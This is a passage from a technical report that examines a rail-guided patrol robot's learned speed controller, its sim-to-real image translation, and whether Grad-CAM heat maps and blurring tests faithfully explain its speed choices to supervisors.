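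In a real market hall, a wall of patterned boxes has high entropy and would slow the robot even with nobody near it. That wastes time but does little harm. Smoke or failed lighting is more serious because it leaves an image with little contrast and few shades, for which the formula gives a higher speed. At an entropy of 3 bits, the best speed in the example is above 1.2 m/s, the speed of the fast patrol, in which the system gives no alarms. The supervisor's dim row, where the robot accelerated to 1.1 m/s, would correspond to an image entropy of about 3.8 bits.

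This prediction comes from the formula, and the trained network may behave differently. Cameras produce more noise in low light, which spreads the pixel values and could raise the entropy again. The network may also respond unpredictably to images unlike any it trained on. Lee and colleagues report no tests in smoke or darkness, so someone would need to test the robot in each condition before relying on it there.

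Even in good light, entropy can barely change when a person appears. Suppose the image of a plain floor has an entropy of 5 bits, and then somebody collapses there. The person fills a twentieth of the image, in eight equally common shades that appear nowhere else in it. The entropy rises to about 5.2 bits and the best speed falls from 0.83 to 0.80 m/s, which nobody in a control room would notice. Entropy doesn't depend on where the pixels are, so scrambling the image wouldn't change it.

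Lee and colleagues recognise part of this problem, writing that noisy backgrounds and other meaningless textures can produce high entropy, and that entropy "does not fully capture task-relevant semantic importance". They defend the measure by arguing that views along a rail have consistent structure, so changes in entropy correlate strongly with changes in visual complexity, and that entropy takes little computation at each step. They give no figure for the correlation. Their caveat covers only scenes that score too high, but a dangerous scene that scores too low is more serious for a supervisor.

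### Why the designers used a network

*A survey on autonomous environmental monitoring approaches* argues for reinforcement learning in monitoring robots because describing the goal in a reward is easier than programming adaptive behaviour by hand. Lee and colleagues apply this argument to patrol speed. They argue that crowds, moving objects and changing light make the best speed difficult to work out analytically. A network can adapt to the raw image without anybody modelling the building.

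This is a good argument against a fixed speed, but a weaker one against a formula, because the paper's reward already implies one. The paper says entropy takes little computation, so a few lines of code could calculate v* from each image, and a supervisor could read those lines. A network might still change speed more smoothly or cope better with a bad image, but the paper does not compare it with a formula.

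The network would have a clearer advantage if the designers rewarded the robot for the falls and fires it detected. No simple formula would then give the best speed, and the network would have to learn which features of a scene matter. The controller would also be harder to explain, because no one-line rule would summarise its target.

### Repainting real images in the simulator's style

A network trained on computer graphics may fail on photographs, whose textures, lighting and noise differ. Lee's team left the controller unchanged and used a second network to repaint each real image in the simulator's style before passing it to the controller.

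The repainting network comes from CycleGAN, a method Zhu, Park and colleagues introduced in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (2017). It needs a collection of images in each style, but no matching pairs. This suits the rail robot, since nobody has a simulated copy of each photograph. CycleGAN trains two generators, one for each direction of translation, and two discriminators, which classify images as real or generated. It trains each generator to produce images that its discriminator classifies as real.

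Zhu and colleagues point out that a generator could fool the discriminator with convincing images in the right style that have no meaningful connection to the images it received. They therefore also require that translating an image into the other style and back return something close to the original. This discourages errors such as erasing a worker from the picture, because the original would then be harder to recover, but it does not rule them out.

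Lee and colleagues trained CycleGAN on 810 laboratory photographs and 1,000 simulated images. They report that Kernel Inception Distance (KID) fell from 0.357 to 0.261 and the structural similarity index (SSIM) rose from 0.276 to 0.423. KID measures how much two collections of images differ in the features that a standard image-recognition network extracts from them. SSIM measures how similar two images are in brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 when they are identical. The team takes these changes as evidence that the translation preserves edges and layout and supports the transfer of the policy.

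The appendix to Lee's dissertation makes the scores less convincing. It labels the simulated images A and the real ones B, and compares CycleGAN's "fake B" output with the real images. *Paired and Unpaired Image to Image Translation using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2025) sets out the usual notation, in which a generator that receives images from A produces images meant for B. The scores therefore seem to describe the generator that makes simulated images look real, but the robot uses the one that makes real images look simulated.

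Another weakness of the SSIM score is that Lee paired the images by sorting the file names in each folder. The method does not need matching scenes, and the team does not describe any. If the paired images show different scenes, a rise in their average similarity cannot show that a worker in a photograph is still there after repainting. A more direct test would be to photograph the same spot with and without a person and check that the repainted images and the speeds differ accordingly.

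The supervisor sees a sharp video of the hall, while the controller works from a small, repainted version. If the two differ, the supervisor may attribute a speed change to something the controller never received. The dashboard could avoid this by showing the repainted image beside the live one.

### Tests in simulation, laboratory and market

In simulation, the team filled the memory for ten episodes, then trained for another hundred. The score per episode rose from about 1,100 to about 1,600. These totals cannot come from the reward as printed, which is never positive. The program may have added a constant to the reward at each step, which would leave v* unchanged. The formula in the team's 2024 conference paper lacks the minus sign, so it would reward the robot for missing the target. That version cannot have produced the published behaviour, because the trained robot drove fastest in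 the empty area and slowest in the crowded one, as intended.

Lee and colleagues then compared the trained controller with constant speeds of 0.5 and 1.0 m/s. The learned controller stayed closer to zero reward for most of the route and received a much smaller total penalty. The constant 0.5 m/s did worst, which suggests that the best speeds on this route were mostly closer to 1.0 m/s. A constant speed between the two, such as 0.8 m/s, would have been harder to beat, and v* itself, calculated directly from each image, would have been the hardest.

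The comparison also scored all three with the reward used to train the network. It therefore shows that the controller learned its task, but not whether the robot finds more fires or falls. The team could have tested this for falls with its own detector. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Development of Rail-guided Smart Patrol System for Surveillance and Monitoring*, tried that detector on two public video collections, where it missed about 7% and 29% of the falls. Running it on video from the moving robot, once at each fixed speed and once under the learned controller, would show whether adapting the speed helps the robot detect falls.

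The physical test took place on an eight-metre rail in a laboratory, above tables, tools and moving workers. Three nine-second runs produced the 810 photographs, for a total of 27 seconds of patrol, compared with about six minutes for one routine round of the market. Lee and colleagues then ran the controller with the trained generator on the same rail and reported speeds at seven locations. The robot moved slowly past workers and clutter, and fastest where there was little to see.

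This matches the pattern in simulation, but the test was easy. The team used the same 810 photographs to train the generator and to evaluate the system, so the room, the furniture and probably the people were already in the generator's training data. The article does not describe a fixed-speed comparison on the physical rail or a trial in a second room. Lee and colleagues warn that sudden changes of light, motion blur, camera noise and blocked views, all of which occur in a wholesale market, could degrade both the repainting and the choice of speed.

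The trial on the 220-metre market loop used preset speeds and tested the rail, the sensors, the video link and the docking. The 2023 paper reported a run on that loop before the team published the learned controller.

The publications do not always distinguish this trial from the tests of the controller. The journal article's conclusion describes the system as validated "through simulation and on-site deployment", and the examiners' report on Lee's dissertation repeats the claim. The dissertation's abstract is more careful, saying that the market installation verified system integration and operational feasibility, and that the experiments in simulation and on the test track do not fully validate real-world performance. A facility manager who reads that the robot has worked in a market should therefore ask which controller was driving it.

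## What a heat map on the camera image shows

Lee and colleagues compute the rail robot's heat map with Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping). Its warm colours are meant to mark the most influential regions of the image. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed the method mainly for networks that sort images into classes, such as cats and dogs. The calculation also works for a network that outputs a speed, but the colours then mean something different.

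### How Grad-CAM makes the map

A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each feature map responds to one kind of pattern, and each cell holds a number measuring how strongly that pattern appears in one part of the image. Grad-CAM uses the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. Selvaraju and colleagues expect this layer to offer the best compromise between identifying objects and locating them, because later convolutional layers respond to whole objects and their parts, while the fully connected layers after them do not preserve position.

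For a speed v, the method has five steps:

1. The network processes the image as usual, and the program keeps the last feature maps. Aₖ(i, j) is the value of feature map k in row i and column j.
2. The program works backwards from the speed to find the gradient ∂v/∂Aₖ(i, j), the rate at which v would change if the value in that cell rose slightly.
3. It averages the gradients over the Z cells of each feature map, which gives one weight per map: wₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂v/∂Aₖ(i, j).
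4. It multiplies each feature map by its weight and adds the results cell by cell: L(i, j) = Σ wₖ Aₖ(i, j), where the sum covers all the feature maps.
5. It enlarges the grid L to the size of the image, filling in the values between cells by interpolation, and colours the result.

Lee and colleagues chose Grad-CAM because it needs only one backward pass through the network and no retraining, and because its result can be laid over the camera image. Two alternatives, LIME and SHAP, need far more computation because they run the network many times on altered copies of the input. Lee and colleagues also argue that Grad-CAM extends naturally to continuous outputs such as speed, and Selvaraju and colleagues allow its use with any output that has a gradient.

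The saving in computing time matters most on a live dashboard, which the rail robot does not have yet. Lee and colleagues computed their maps offline, so the maps could not slow the control loop. A map that arrives after the patrol can help with an incident review, but not with a decision the supervisor has to make in 18 seconds.

### When the output is a speed

Selvaraju and colleagues also set every negative value to zero before enlarging the grid, a step the list above omits. If the network has answered "dog", a region with a negative value probably belongs to another class, such as "cat", and somebody asking about the dog does not need to see it. A second map, computed for "cat", would show that region.

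Speed is a single number, so a negative value marks a region that lowered the speed rather than evidence for another class. Supervisors care about those regions at least as much as the ones that raised it. Lee and colleagues print the formula without the clipping step, so their L keeps its negative values. The formula doesn't specify how those values become colours, and different choices can reverse which regions stand out.

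An imaginary robot's camera image has four cells. The first contains a worker, the next two are empty, and the last contains a closed shutter. One feature map responds to people and has the value 4 in the worker's cell. Its weight is −0.5 because people slow this robot down. Another map responds to shutters, with the value 1 in the last cell and a weight of 0.5. Multiplying each map by its weight and adding the results cell by cell gives −2, 0, 0 and 0.5.

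| Treatment of the summed values | Worker | Empty | Empty | Shutter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Set negatives to zero, then rescale to 0–1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rescale everything to 0–1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Take absolute values, then rescale to 0–1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Reverse the signs, set negatives to zero, then rescale | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The worker has four times as much influence as the shutter, yet clipping erases the worker from the map. Rescaling without clipping is worse for a supervisor, because the worker becomes the coldest cell and the empty cells, which had no influence, look almost as hot as the shutter. Taking absolute values makes the worker the hottest cell but shows things that slow the robot and things that speed it up on the same colour scale. The last row follows what Selvaraju and colleagues call a counterfactual explanation, which highlights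 the regions that count against the network's answer. When the answer is a speed, these are the regions that slow the robot.

Researchers who work on image classes also disagree about negative values. *Grad-CAM++* (2017) uses only positive gradients in its weights and reports poor results when negative ones are included. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) argues that clipping discards information, and its own variant worked best without clipping. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) calls clipping a heuristic but defends applying it after the sum. The name Grad-CAM doesn't show how a program treats negative gradients, because some programs with that name drop them before averaging, according to *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022). In the four-cell example, such a program would give the worker feature map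 a weight of zero if the gradients behind that weight were all negative.

The rail robot's Grad-CAM code, which Lee and colleagues supply with the article, may also differ from the printed formula by clipping or taking absolute values. Lee writes in the dissertation that, for tests in which parts of the image were blurred, each map was first rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If the code does not clip, this rescaling is the treatment that made the worker coldest.

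Lee and colleagues report strong activation around workers at places where the robot drove slowly. Read literally, the printed formula would make a highlighted worker a reason to drive faster. If workers lower the speed, absolute values or reversed signs would produce this activation, but the printed formula would not.

A map in two colours would avoid the problem without extra computation. If blue marked regions that lower the speed and red marked regions that raise it, the worker in the example would be deep blue and the shutter pale red. Until a maker supplies such a map, a supervisor should ask what a warm colour means for the speed.

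### One weight for the whole image

Grad-CAM's third step causes a separate error because it gives each feature map one averaged weight for the whole image. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) showed that this averaging can highlight places the network did not use.

Suppose a feature map responds to upright edges and has the value 2 both on a worker to the left and on a shelf to the right. The network has learned to lower the speed for upright edges on the left and raise it slightly for those on the right, so the gradients are −0.6 and +0.2. Their average is −0.2, so Grad-CAM gives both places −0.4. The shelf then appears to have slowed the robot, although it actually raised the speed slightly. HiResCAM, the alternative that Draelos and Carin propose, multiplies each cell by its own gradient instead of the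 average, which gives the worker −1.2 and the shelf +0.4.

The rail robot's network could easily behave like this. Its fully connected layers have separate weights for each of the 4,096 image features, so the same pattern can affect the speed differently depending on where it appears. But HiResCAM would not fully solve the problem. Draelos and Carin prove that it highlights only places the network used when a single fully connected layer follows the convolutions, whereas the rail robot's actor has two such layers and then an output unit. They know of no gradient-based method with this guarantee for networks of that kind. They recommend that designers of sensitive applications choose a network with a simpler ending, which a maker would have to do before training.

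People do not necessarily notice the error. Draelos and Carin compared the two methods on networks that ended in one layer, where only HiResCAM was provably exact. They showed 250 pairs of maps, one from Grad-CAM and one from HiResCAM, to 42 online workers without telling them which was which. For most of the 20 kinds of object, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM highlight to be bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. When the object was a person, they chose Grad-CAM as more focused 65% of the time and HiResCAM 22% of the time.

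The less accurate maps were therefore often more plausible, meaning they looked more reasonable to people. Plausibility is different from faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what drove the output. Draelos and Carin give the example of a network that recognises trains by their tracks. A faithful map would highlight the tracks, but a viewer who expected it to highlight the train would call it a bad map. Similarly, a warm patch over a worker does not prove that the robot chose its speed because of the worker.

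### What the map leaves out

A map with correct signs and no averaging would still omit much of what determines the speed. The robot's current speed is the network's 4,097th input. It enters after the convolutional layers and corresponds to no part of the image. Two identical images can therefore lead to different speeds, and nothing on either map would explain the difference. Lee acknowledges that maps of this kind may miss non-visual factors. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) shows how much a vehicle's own speed can matter. It maps the places around an intersection where other road users would affect an autonomous car's driving. The places were the same whether the car was travelling at 20 or 50 km/h, but the size of the effect changed greatly.

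The heat map also doesn't show the training objective. A supervisor who sees a warm patch on a worker will probably conclude that the robot slows down for people, but training rewarded the network for matching the robot's speed to image entropy. Pixels in rare shades add the most to entropy, so a map of what training rewarded would highlight those shades wherever they appeared, whether on a worker's jacket or on a crate.

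A heat map also has difficulty showing that the robot reacted to something missing from the image. In the dim row from the earlier example, the robot may speed up because the image contains so little. If the feature maps respond weakly everywhere, the sums in step 4 are all close to zero. Rescaling then stretches the small differences between them across the full range of colours, so the supervisor sees weak responses in vivid colours.

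The map omits anything outside the colour camera's view, and it is coarser than it looks. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, the last layer has 14 by 14 cells. The rail robot's publications do not give the size of its last layer, but its 4,096 features could be 64 maps of 8 by 8 cells. In a view 3.46 metres wide, each cell would then cover about 43 centimetres of floor. Interpolation turns these squares into rounded patches, so the supervisor can learn little about an object's outline from the shape of the patch over it.

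### The authors' readings at seven places

Lee and colleagues looked at the robot's speed and heat map at seven places, first in simulation and then on the laboratory rail. In simulation, they found the strongest influence at the second and third places, where the speed was still changing. They read the laboratory maps in more detail.

| Place | Speed | Heat map | How Lee and colleagues read it |
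|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Low | Strong around workers and cluttered background | The model correctly identified areas of high surveillance priority |
| 3 and 4 | Rising | Broader and more intense | The scene was moderately complex but safe to pass faster |
| 5 | Highest | One narrow region | There was little to see and nothing moving |
| 6 and 7 | Slowing down and speeding up | Wide again | The model adapts its attention to the scene |

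The readings give no consistent rule linking the heat map to speed, although each sounds sensible alone. Broad activation occurs when speed is rising at places 3 and 4, but at the end of the rail it occurs both when the robot slows down and when it speeds up. A supervisor who saw a broad warm area on the dashboard could not tell from it whether the robot was about to speed up or slow down. Accepting the readings also means assuming that the network makes judgements about safety, which it was not trained to do.

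Comparing the intensity of maps from different places is also risky. If the program rescales each map separately, the hottest region is always fully red, whether it changed the speed by 0.3 m/s or 0.003 m/s. The article does not make clear whether the published maps share one scale. If they do not, "more intense" at places 3 and 4 describes only how the colours are spread within each image.

It is hard to think of a map that Lee and colleagues would have counted against the policy. They could have made the exercise a test by writing down a prediction before looking at the maps, such as that the warm area would shrink as the speed rose. Places 3 and 4 would have contradicted that prediction. Or they could have named regions that should not matter, such as a reflection on a wet floor, and checked how often these turned warm.

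Selvaraju and colleagues give an example in which heat maps did reveal a fault in a model. They trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, and it was right on only 82% of new test images. The heat maps showed that it was using faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the team added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, accuracy rose to 90%. The maps were informative here because everyone could agree beforehand that a hairstyle is a bad reason to call somebody a nurse.

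*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that researchers typically make heat maps for one trained agent in a few situations and interpret them by eye. Maps from seven places on an eight-metre rail fit that description. They can suggest what to test, but a manager should not treat them as evidence that the controller attends to the right things.

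### Maps of raw and repainted images

Lee and colleagues gave the speed network the same laboratory scene as a raw photograph and as the repainted image it normally receives, then compared the heat maps. The map for the repainted image highlighted the person and the work area more clearly than the map for the raw photograph, which was diffuse and matched the important objects poorly. They conclude that repainting preserves the features that matter for the explanation and improves the match between the scene and the network's attention.

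The result makes sense, since the network had trained only on simulated images. But it comes from comparing one pair of pictures by eye, and a tidier heat map does not show that the robot chose a better speed. If the repainting network drew a convincing worker where there was none, the heat map could highlight that worker just as neatly.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *XAI-Guided Fourier Domain Generalisation for Pure-Simulation Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning* that unconstrained image translation may alter the structures a robot steers by, such as lane edges and the layout of obstacles. A supervisor should therefore see the heat map on the translated image, where such a change would be visible.

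A network's design can change how focused its maps look even when the task stays the same, so a diffuse map is not always a sign of confusion. *Rethinking Implicit Spatial Representation in Visuomotor Policy Learning* (2026) compared robot arm policies that condense their image features in different ways. Policies that took the average or maximum of each feature tended to produce diffuse maps, while a method that preserves where features occur produced maps concentrated on the object and the gripper.

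For the rail robot, the same network produced both heat maps, so the difference between them comes from the input image. A more modest use for the comparison might be to detect when the repainting has failed. If maps usually become diffuse when the network receives unfamiliar images, a sudden loss of focus could warn the control room. Somebody would first have to measure how often the warning was right.

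### Heat maps for other robots and agents

Hachaj and Piekarczyk (2025), in *On Explainability of Reinforcement Learning-Based Machine Learning Agents*, applied Grad-CAM to agents trained in Unity, the game engine Lee's team also used. They handle the sign problem by clipping negative values and rescaling the rest to between 0 and 1. This is reasonable because their agents choose from a short list of actions, so each action can have its own map. They then divide the image into up to nine regions named after compass directions and identify the kinds of object in each. A message such as "person, north-west" would be easier for a supervisor to use than a coloured patch, provided the region influenced the decision.

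Yao and colleagues worked with the Duckiebot, a small camera-driven robot whose network outputs a command for each of two wheels. They chose DeepLIFT over Grad-CAM, which they considered efficient but usually coarse. DeepLIFT scores every pixel by comparing the network's response to an image with its response to a reference input. They added up the absolute scores for both wheels and rescaled the total, so the map cannot show whether an obstacle made the robot turn left, turn right or slow down. A supervisor would need that information, but they did not, because they used the map to protect important parts of the image while altering the rest during training.

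*DynaFLIP* (2026) computes Grad-CAM for the negative squared error between the robot's action and the correct one, so warm regions are those that helped the robot act accurately. For the rail robot, a natural choice for the correct action is the best speed v* that follows from its reward. The target would then be −(v − v*)², and its gradient is the ordinary speed gradient multiplied by −2(v − v*). The map is therefore the same as the ordinary speed map when the robot drives too slowly, has every sign reversed when it drives too fast, and is blank when it drives at exactly v*. A supervisor who can't see whether the robot was above or below v* could badly misread this map.

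*GRAF-VLA* (Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis, 2026) covers the inputs missing from a heat map. Its method explains the actions of robot arms that follow written instructions. It scores the image regions, the words and the readings of the robot's own position in a single backward pass. For the rail robot, a similar display could put a bar for the current speed beside the picture.

Their maps also show how a warm region can mislead. The maps repeatedly highlighted image corners that had nothing to do with the task. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this to the type of network involved, a transformer. Transformers are known to store information about the whole scene in patches with little visual detail. The corner patches may therefore have influenced the arm, as the map indicates, even though nothing visible in the corners did. In another run, the instruction was to put a bowl on a plate. At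 the start, "bowl" scored highest among the words, but the warmest part of the image was a bottle.

A robot with several cameras gives its supervisor more heat maps to read. *TuringPAI* (2026) maps the influences on a car's planned path across seven camera views. One version of its driving network tended to concentrate on key objects and respond less to sky, buildings and vegetation than the other, but the pattern varied from view to view. A supervisor watching a free-moving robot turn a corner does not have time to study fourteen heat maps, as an engineer comparing the two versions would.

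Software could read the maps instead. *Can Attribution Predict Planning Errors?* (2026) investigates whether patterns in such maps can predict when a six-camera driving system will plan a bad path. If this worked for patrol robots, an alarm could alert the control room when the network relied on the wrong parts of the image, and nobody would have to interpret colours during a patrol.

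## Testing whether a heat map matches the decision

Asking people whether a heat map makes sense measures its plausibility but cannot show that it is faithful to the network's decision. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, warn that user studies alone might measure only how convincing the maps look. A test of faithfulness has to change the image or the network and check whether the robot's chosen speed or the map changes as it should.

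A buyer who chooses a control network by how sensible its heat maps look may pick the least robust one. *Enhancing Visual Domain Robustness in Behaviour Cloning via Saliency-Guided Augmentation* (2026) compared heat maps from three kinds of control network in experiments with robot arms. In its examples, the simplest network, which ignored earlier images, had the maps closest to human intuition. The maps of the other two sometimes focused on things people would consider trivial, but those networks coped better when the background changed.

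### Blurring parts of the image

The usual check is a perturbation test. For the rail robot, an engineer would record the speed the network chooses for an image, blur the region the heat map highlights, and run the network again. If the map is faithful, this should change the speed more than blurring a randomly chosen, unhighlighted region of the same size. The second blur serves as a control because any blur makes the image unusual, which alone could change the speed.

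In image classification, researchers often test a heat map by blurring or removing pixels step by step. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) did this for Grad-CAM on 200 test images, removing the hottest pixels first and recording how fast the network's confidence fell. It also started from a blurred image and restored the hottest pixels first, then repeated both tests with the pixels in random order. *Learn to Rank* (2026) adds a run that removes the least highlighted regions first, which should barely affect the network. A network that outputs a speed has no confidence score, so the test would record the change in speed instead.

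### The rail robot's blurring experiment

Lee ran a small test of this kind. He used a percentile threshold to select the most and least highlighted pixels in each heat map. He then applied the same Gaussian blur to the highlighted region, the unhighlighted region or a random selection of pixels. He kept the network's current-speed input fixed so that only the image changed. The dissertation gives the resulting speeds for one image, and their variance across seven simulated and seven real images.

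| Region blurred | Speed for one image (m/s) | Change (m/s) | Variance, simulated images | Variance, real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.598 | – | 0.00806 | 0.01769 |
| Highlighted | 0.604 | +0.006 | 0.00746 | 0.01367 |
| Unhighlighted | 0.562 | −0.036 | 0.01014 | 0.02775 |
| Random | 0.588 | −0.010 | 0.00785 | 0.01852 |

In chapter 5, Lee writes that blurring the highlighted regions tends to change the speed more than blurring the other regions, and that this holds consistently across simulated and real images. But in the chapter's example, blurring the unhighlighted region changed the speed six times as much as blurring the highlighted one. The random blur also had a larger effect than blurring the highlighted region.

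The results in the appendix don't support the claim either. In both sets of images, the variance was highest when the unhighlighted regions were blurred and lowest when the highlighted regions were blurred. Lee describes this pattern correctly in the appendix, but still concludes that the results show a "qualitative alignment" between the heat maps and the network's sensitivity. He doesn't explain how the results fit the statement in chapter 5.

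Lee writes that the analysis is not meant to validate the causal correctness or faithfulness of the explanations, and he leaves quantitative evaluation to future work. This limit is fair for a small experiment, but it fits poorly with his stated aim for the heat map, which is to let administrators and users "understand the reasons behind the robot's decisions". A supervisor who wants the reason for a speed is asking what caused it. The blurring experiment could have helped answer that, since changing one part of the input while holding the rest fixed is a standard way to look for a cause.

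### Why variance is the wrong measure

The variance across seven images measures how much the speeds differ from one image to the next, not how far the blur moved each speed. A hypothetical network that chooses 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 m/s for three images shows the difference.

| Blur | Speeds afterwards (m/s) | Variance | Mean absolute change (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.040 | – |
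| A | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0 | 0.133 |
| B | 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 | 0.040 | 0.200 |
| C | 0.45, 0.7, 0.95 | 0.063 | 0.033 |

Blur B shifts every speed by 0.2 m/s and leaves the variance unchanged. Blur C changes the speeds least but produces the highest variance. Ranking the blurs by variance would therefore misidentify the region that matters most.

The lower variance may even count in the heat map's favour. If v is the original speed and d is the change caused by the blur, then

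Var(v + d) = Var(v) + Var(d) + 2 Cov(v, d).

Var(d) cannot be negative, so the variance can fall only if the covariance is negative. A negative covariance means that the blur tended to bring the higher and lower speeds closer together, as blur A does. That would happen if the highlighted regions contained the details that distinguish busy scenes from bare ones, because without those details the network would output a middling speed for every scene.

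However, the same figures suggest that the unhighlighted regions matter too. The standard deviation of the changes in speed must lie between the difference and the sum of the standard deviations of the speeds before and after blurring. For the real images, that range is 0.016 to about 0.25 m/s for the highlighted regions and 0.034 to about 0.30 m/s for the unhighlighted ones. These ranges overlap almost entirely, so either kind of region could have had the larger effect. With only seven images, a single unusual scene could also account for most of the difference in variance.

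### Problems with the blurred regions

The results are harder to interpret because the blurred regions may have differed in size. Lee gave the random selection the same area as the highlighted region, but does not say whether the unhighlighted region also had that area. If it was larger, blurring it would remove more of the image, which alone might change the speed more.

The random control has a different weakness. Lee blurred randomly chosen pixels, which leaves sharp pixels around many of the blurred ones, so the network may still detect the shapes. A continuous blurred patch hides much more. *PerturbationDrive* (2026), a framework for testing driver-assistance systems, removes small scattered areas from its masks and can join the rest into continuous regions.

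A better control masks a region of the same shape elsewhere in the image. *See like a Robot* (2026) used this control and a mask of randomly scattered pixels to test a robot arm on eight pick-and-place tasks. The arm still succeeded 51.5% of the time when the mask covered an irrelevant place and 52.5% of the time with the scattered mask. Masking the target object and the robot lowered its success further. All three masks covered the same number of pixels, so the amount of missing data cannot explain the difference.

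Negative values in the heat map may be another problem. If Lee's code kept them when it rescaled the map, the lowest values would mark the regions that reduced the speed most. His "low-attention" regions would then include some of the most influential parts of the image, which could explain why blurring them had such a large effect. But blurring something that slows the robot should normally make it go faster, and in Lee's example the speed fell.

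### What a paired test would compute

A paired test compares each image with its own blurred versions. For n images, the average effect of blurring one kind of region is

D = (1/n) Σ |vᵢ′ − vᵢ|,

where vᵢ is the original speed for image i and vᵢ′ is the speed after blurring. The engineer would calculate D for the highlighted, unhighlighted and random regions. The map passes if D is clearly larger for the highlighted regions, with a confidence interval based on the differences within each image. For Lee's single example, the three values are 0.006, 0.036 and 0.010 m/s, and the map fails.

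The regions should have equal areas and similar shapes, and each image should have several random regions so that one lucky placement does not decide the result. The test also needs hundreds of images from different places and times of day, since successive frames from one patrol are nearly identical. The engineer should keep the signed changes as well, to find out whether the highlighted regions raised or lowered the speed.

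As a first step, Lee could publish the 56 speeds summarised in his variance tables, four for each of 14 images. Anyone could then calculate the paired changes without another experiment, although 14 images would still be too few to settle whether the heat maps match the decisions.

### Randomising the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this kind of heat map, also called a saliency map, by changing the network while keeping the image the same. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputed the map at each stage. A map that hardly changes after the network has lost what it learned cannot be explaining what the network learned.

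They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training labels but did no better than chance on new images. A useful map should look different for such a network than for one trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with Grad-CAM to show finer detail, did not change when the weights were randomised. This supports Lee's choice of ordinary Grad-CAM, but passing is only a minimum requirement, because a map that depends on the network's weights can still highlight the wrong region. Grad-CAM's result was also less clear for a large network trained on photographs, where its maps stayed among the most similar to the originals by SSIM, a measure of structural similarity.

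Adebayo and colleagues found that looking at the maps was a poor way to spot failures. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference image to the actual one, still showed the outline of a bird after they had randomised several blocks of the network's layers. But the signs of the map's values were scrambled, so its correlation with the original map fell to almost zero when signs were included. A display that shows only absolute values would hide this. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no trained network, also produced pictures much like some of the heat maps.

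Others have disputed how many methods fail. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that randomising a network's weights changed the maps from every method it tested that leaves the gradient calculation unmodified. It also found that the results depended on how the random weights were generated. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modified a method that multiplies each pixel by its gradient. When the network was trained on shuffled labels, a handwritten 3 remained visible in the original method's map until the modification removed it. Both papers accept that a map should change when the network does.

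The check would take little work for the rail robot. Lee's team could randomise the speed network's last layers, recompute the maps for the seven places on the laboratory rail, and see whether the workers are still highlighted.

### Testing the stories people tell about maps

Even a faithful map can lead people to a false explanation. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed 11 papers that used heat maps to explain agents trained by reinforcement learning to play Atari games. Of the 46 claims based on the maps, 40 offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with additional or more direct experimental evidence.

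Atrey and colleagues then tested three such explanations by changing the game, using three types of heat map each time. In Breakout, players bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and a popular explanation is that agents learn to aim through a gap in the wall. The map highlighted the gap, but when the researchers moved the wall sideways, the strength of the highlighting varied with the gap's position. This would not be expected from an agent that had learned to aim at gaps in general.

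In the maze game Amidar, the maps often highlighted the displayed score, which suggested that the agent used it as a guide. When Atrey and colleagues reset the score, randomised it, froze it or made it count down, the agent's play worsened to different degrees, but the highlighting on the score remained much the same. Over 1,000 frames, they also found no meaningful relationship between an enemy's distance from the agent and its highlighting, although the agent had seemed to pay more attention to enemies that came close. Moving the enemies closer made almost no difference to the highlighting.

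They conclude that heat maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but cannot explain it by themselves. The Breakout result is stronger evidence against people's readings of the maps than against the maps themselves. If the network treats gaps differently depending on their position, a map that changes with the position is faithful. The Amidar score result is more troubling for the maps, because the agent's performance changed while the map stayed nearly the same.

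Lee and colleagues' claim about the workers highlighted in their laboratory maps resembles those in this survey. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating such a claim in three parts: what the map highlights, what the network has supposedly learned, and what behaviour should follow. For the rail robot, the claim would be that the map highlights workers because the network has learned to recognise people, and that the robot therefore slows down near them. An engineer could test this by moving a worker to the other side of the aisle.

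### When the test depends on the type of blur

A benchmark by Huber and colleagues shows that perturbation tests also have a weakness. They tested five methods that make heat maps by altering parts of the image and measuring the effect on the network. The agents were trained on four Atari games, and the tests used 1,000 game states per agent. For each map, they started with a fully obscured screen, uncovered the pixels the map ranked highest, and measured how quickly the agent's evaluation of its original move recovered. They obscured the screen with black in some runs and random colours in others, and used randomly generated maps as a baseline.

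No method did well in every version of the test. On Pac-Man, a method called SARFA scored 1.70 when the test used black, far above the 0.06 for random maps. When the test used random colours, SARFA scored −0.74, below the random maps' −0.22. In two other games, random maps beat every method on this measure with random colours, but the scores varied so much between states that these small differences mean little.

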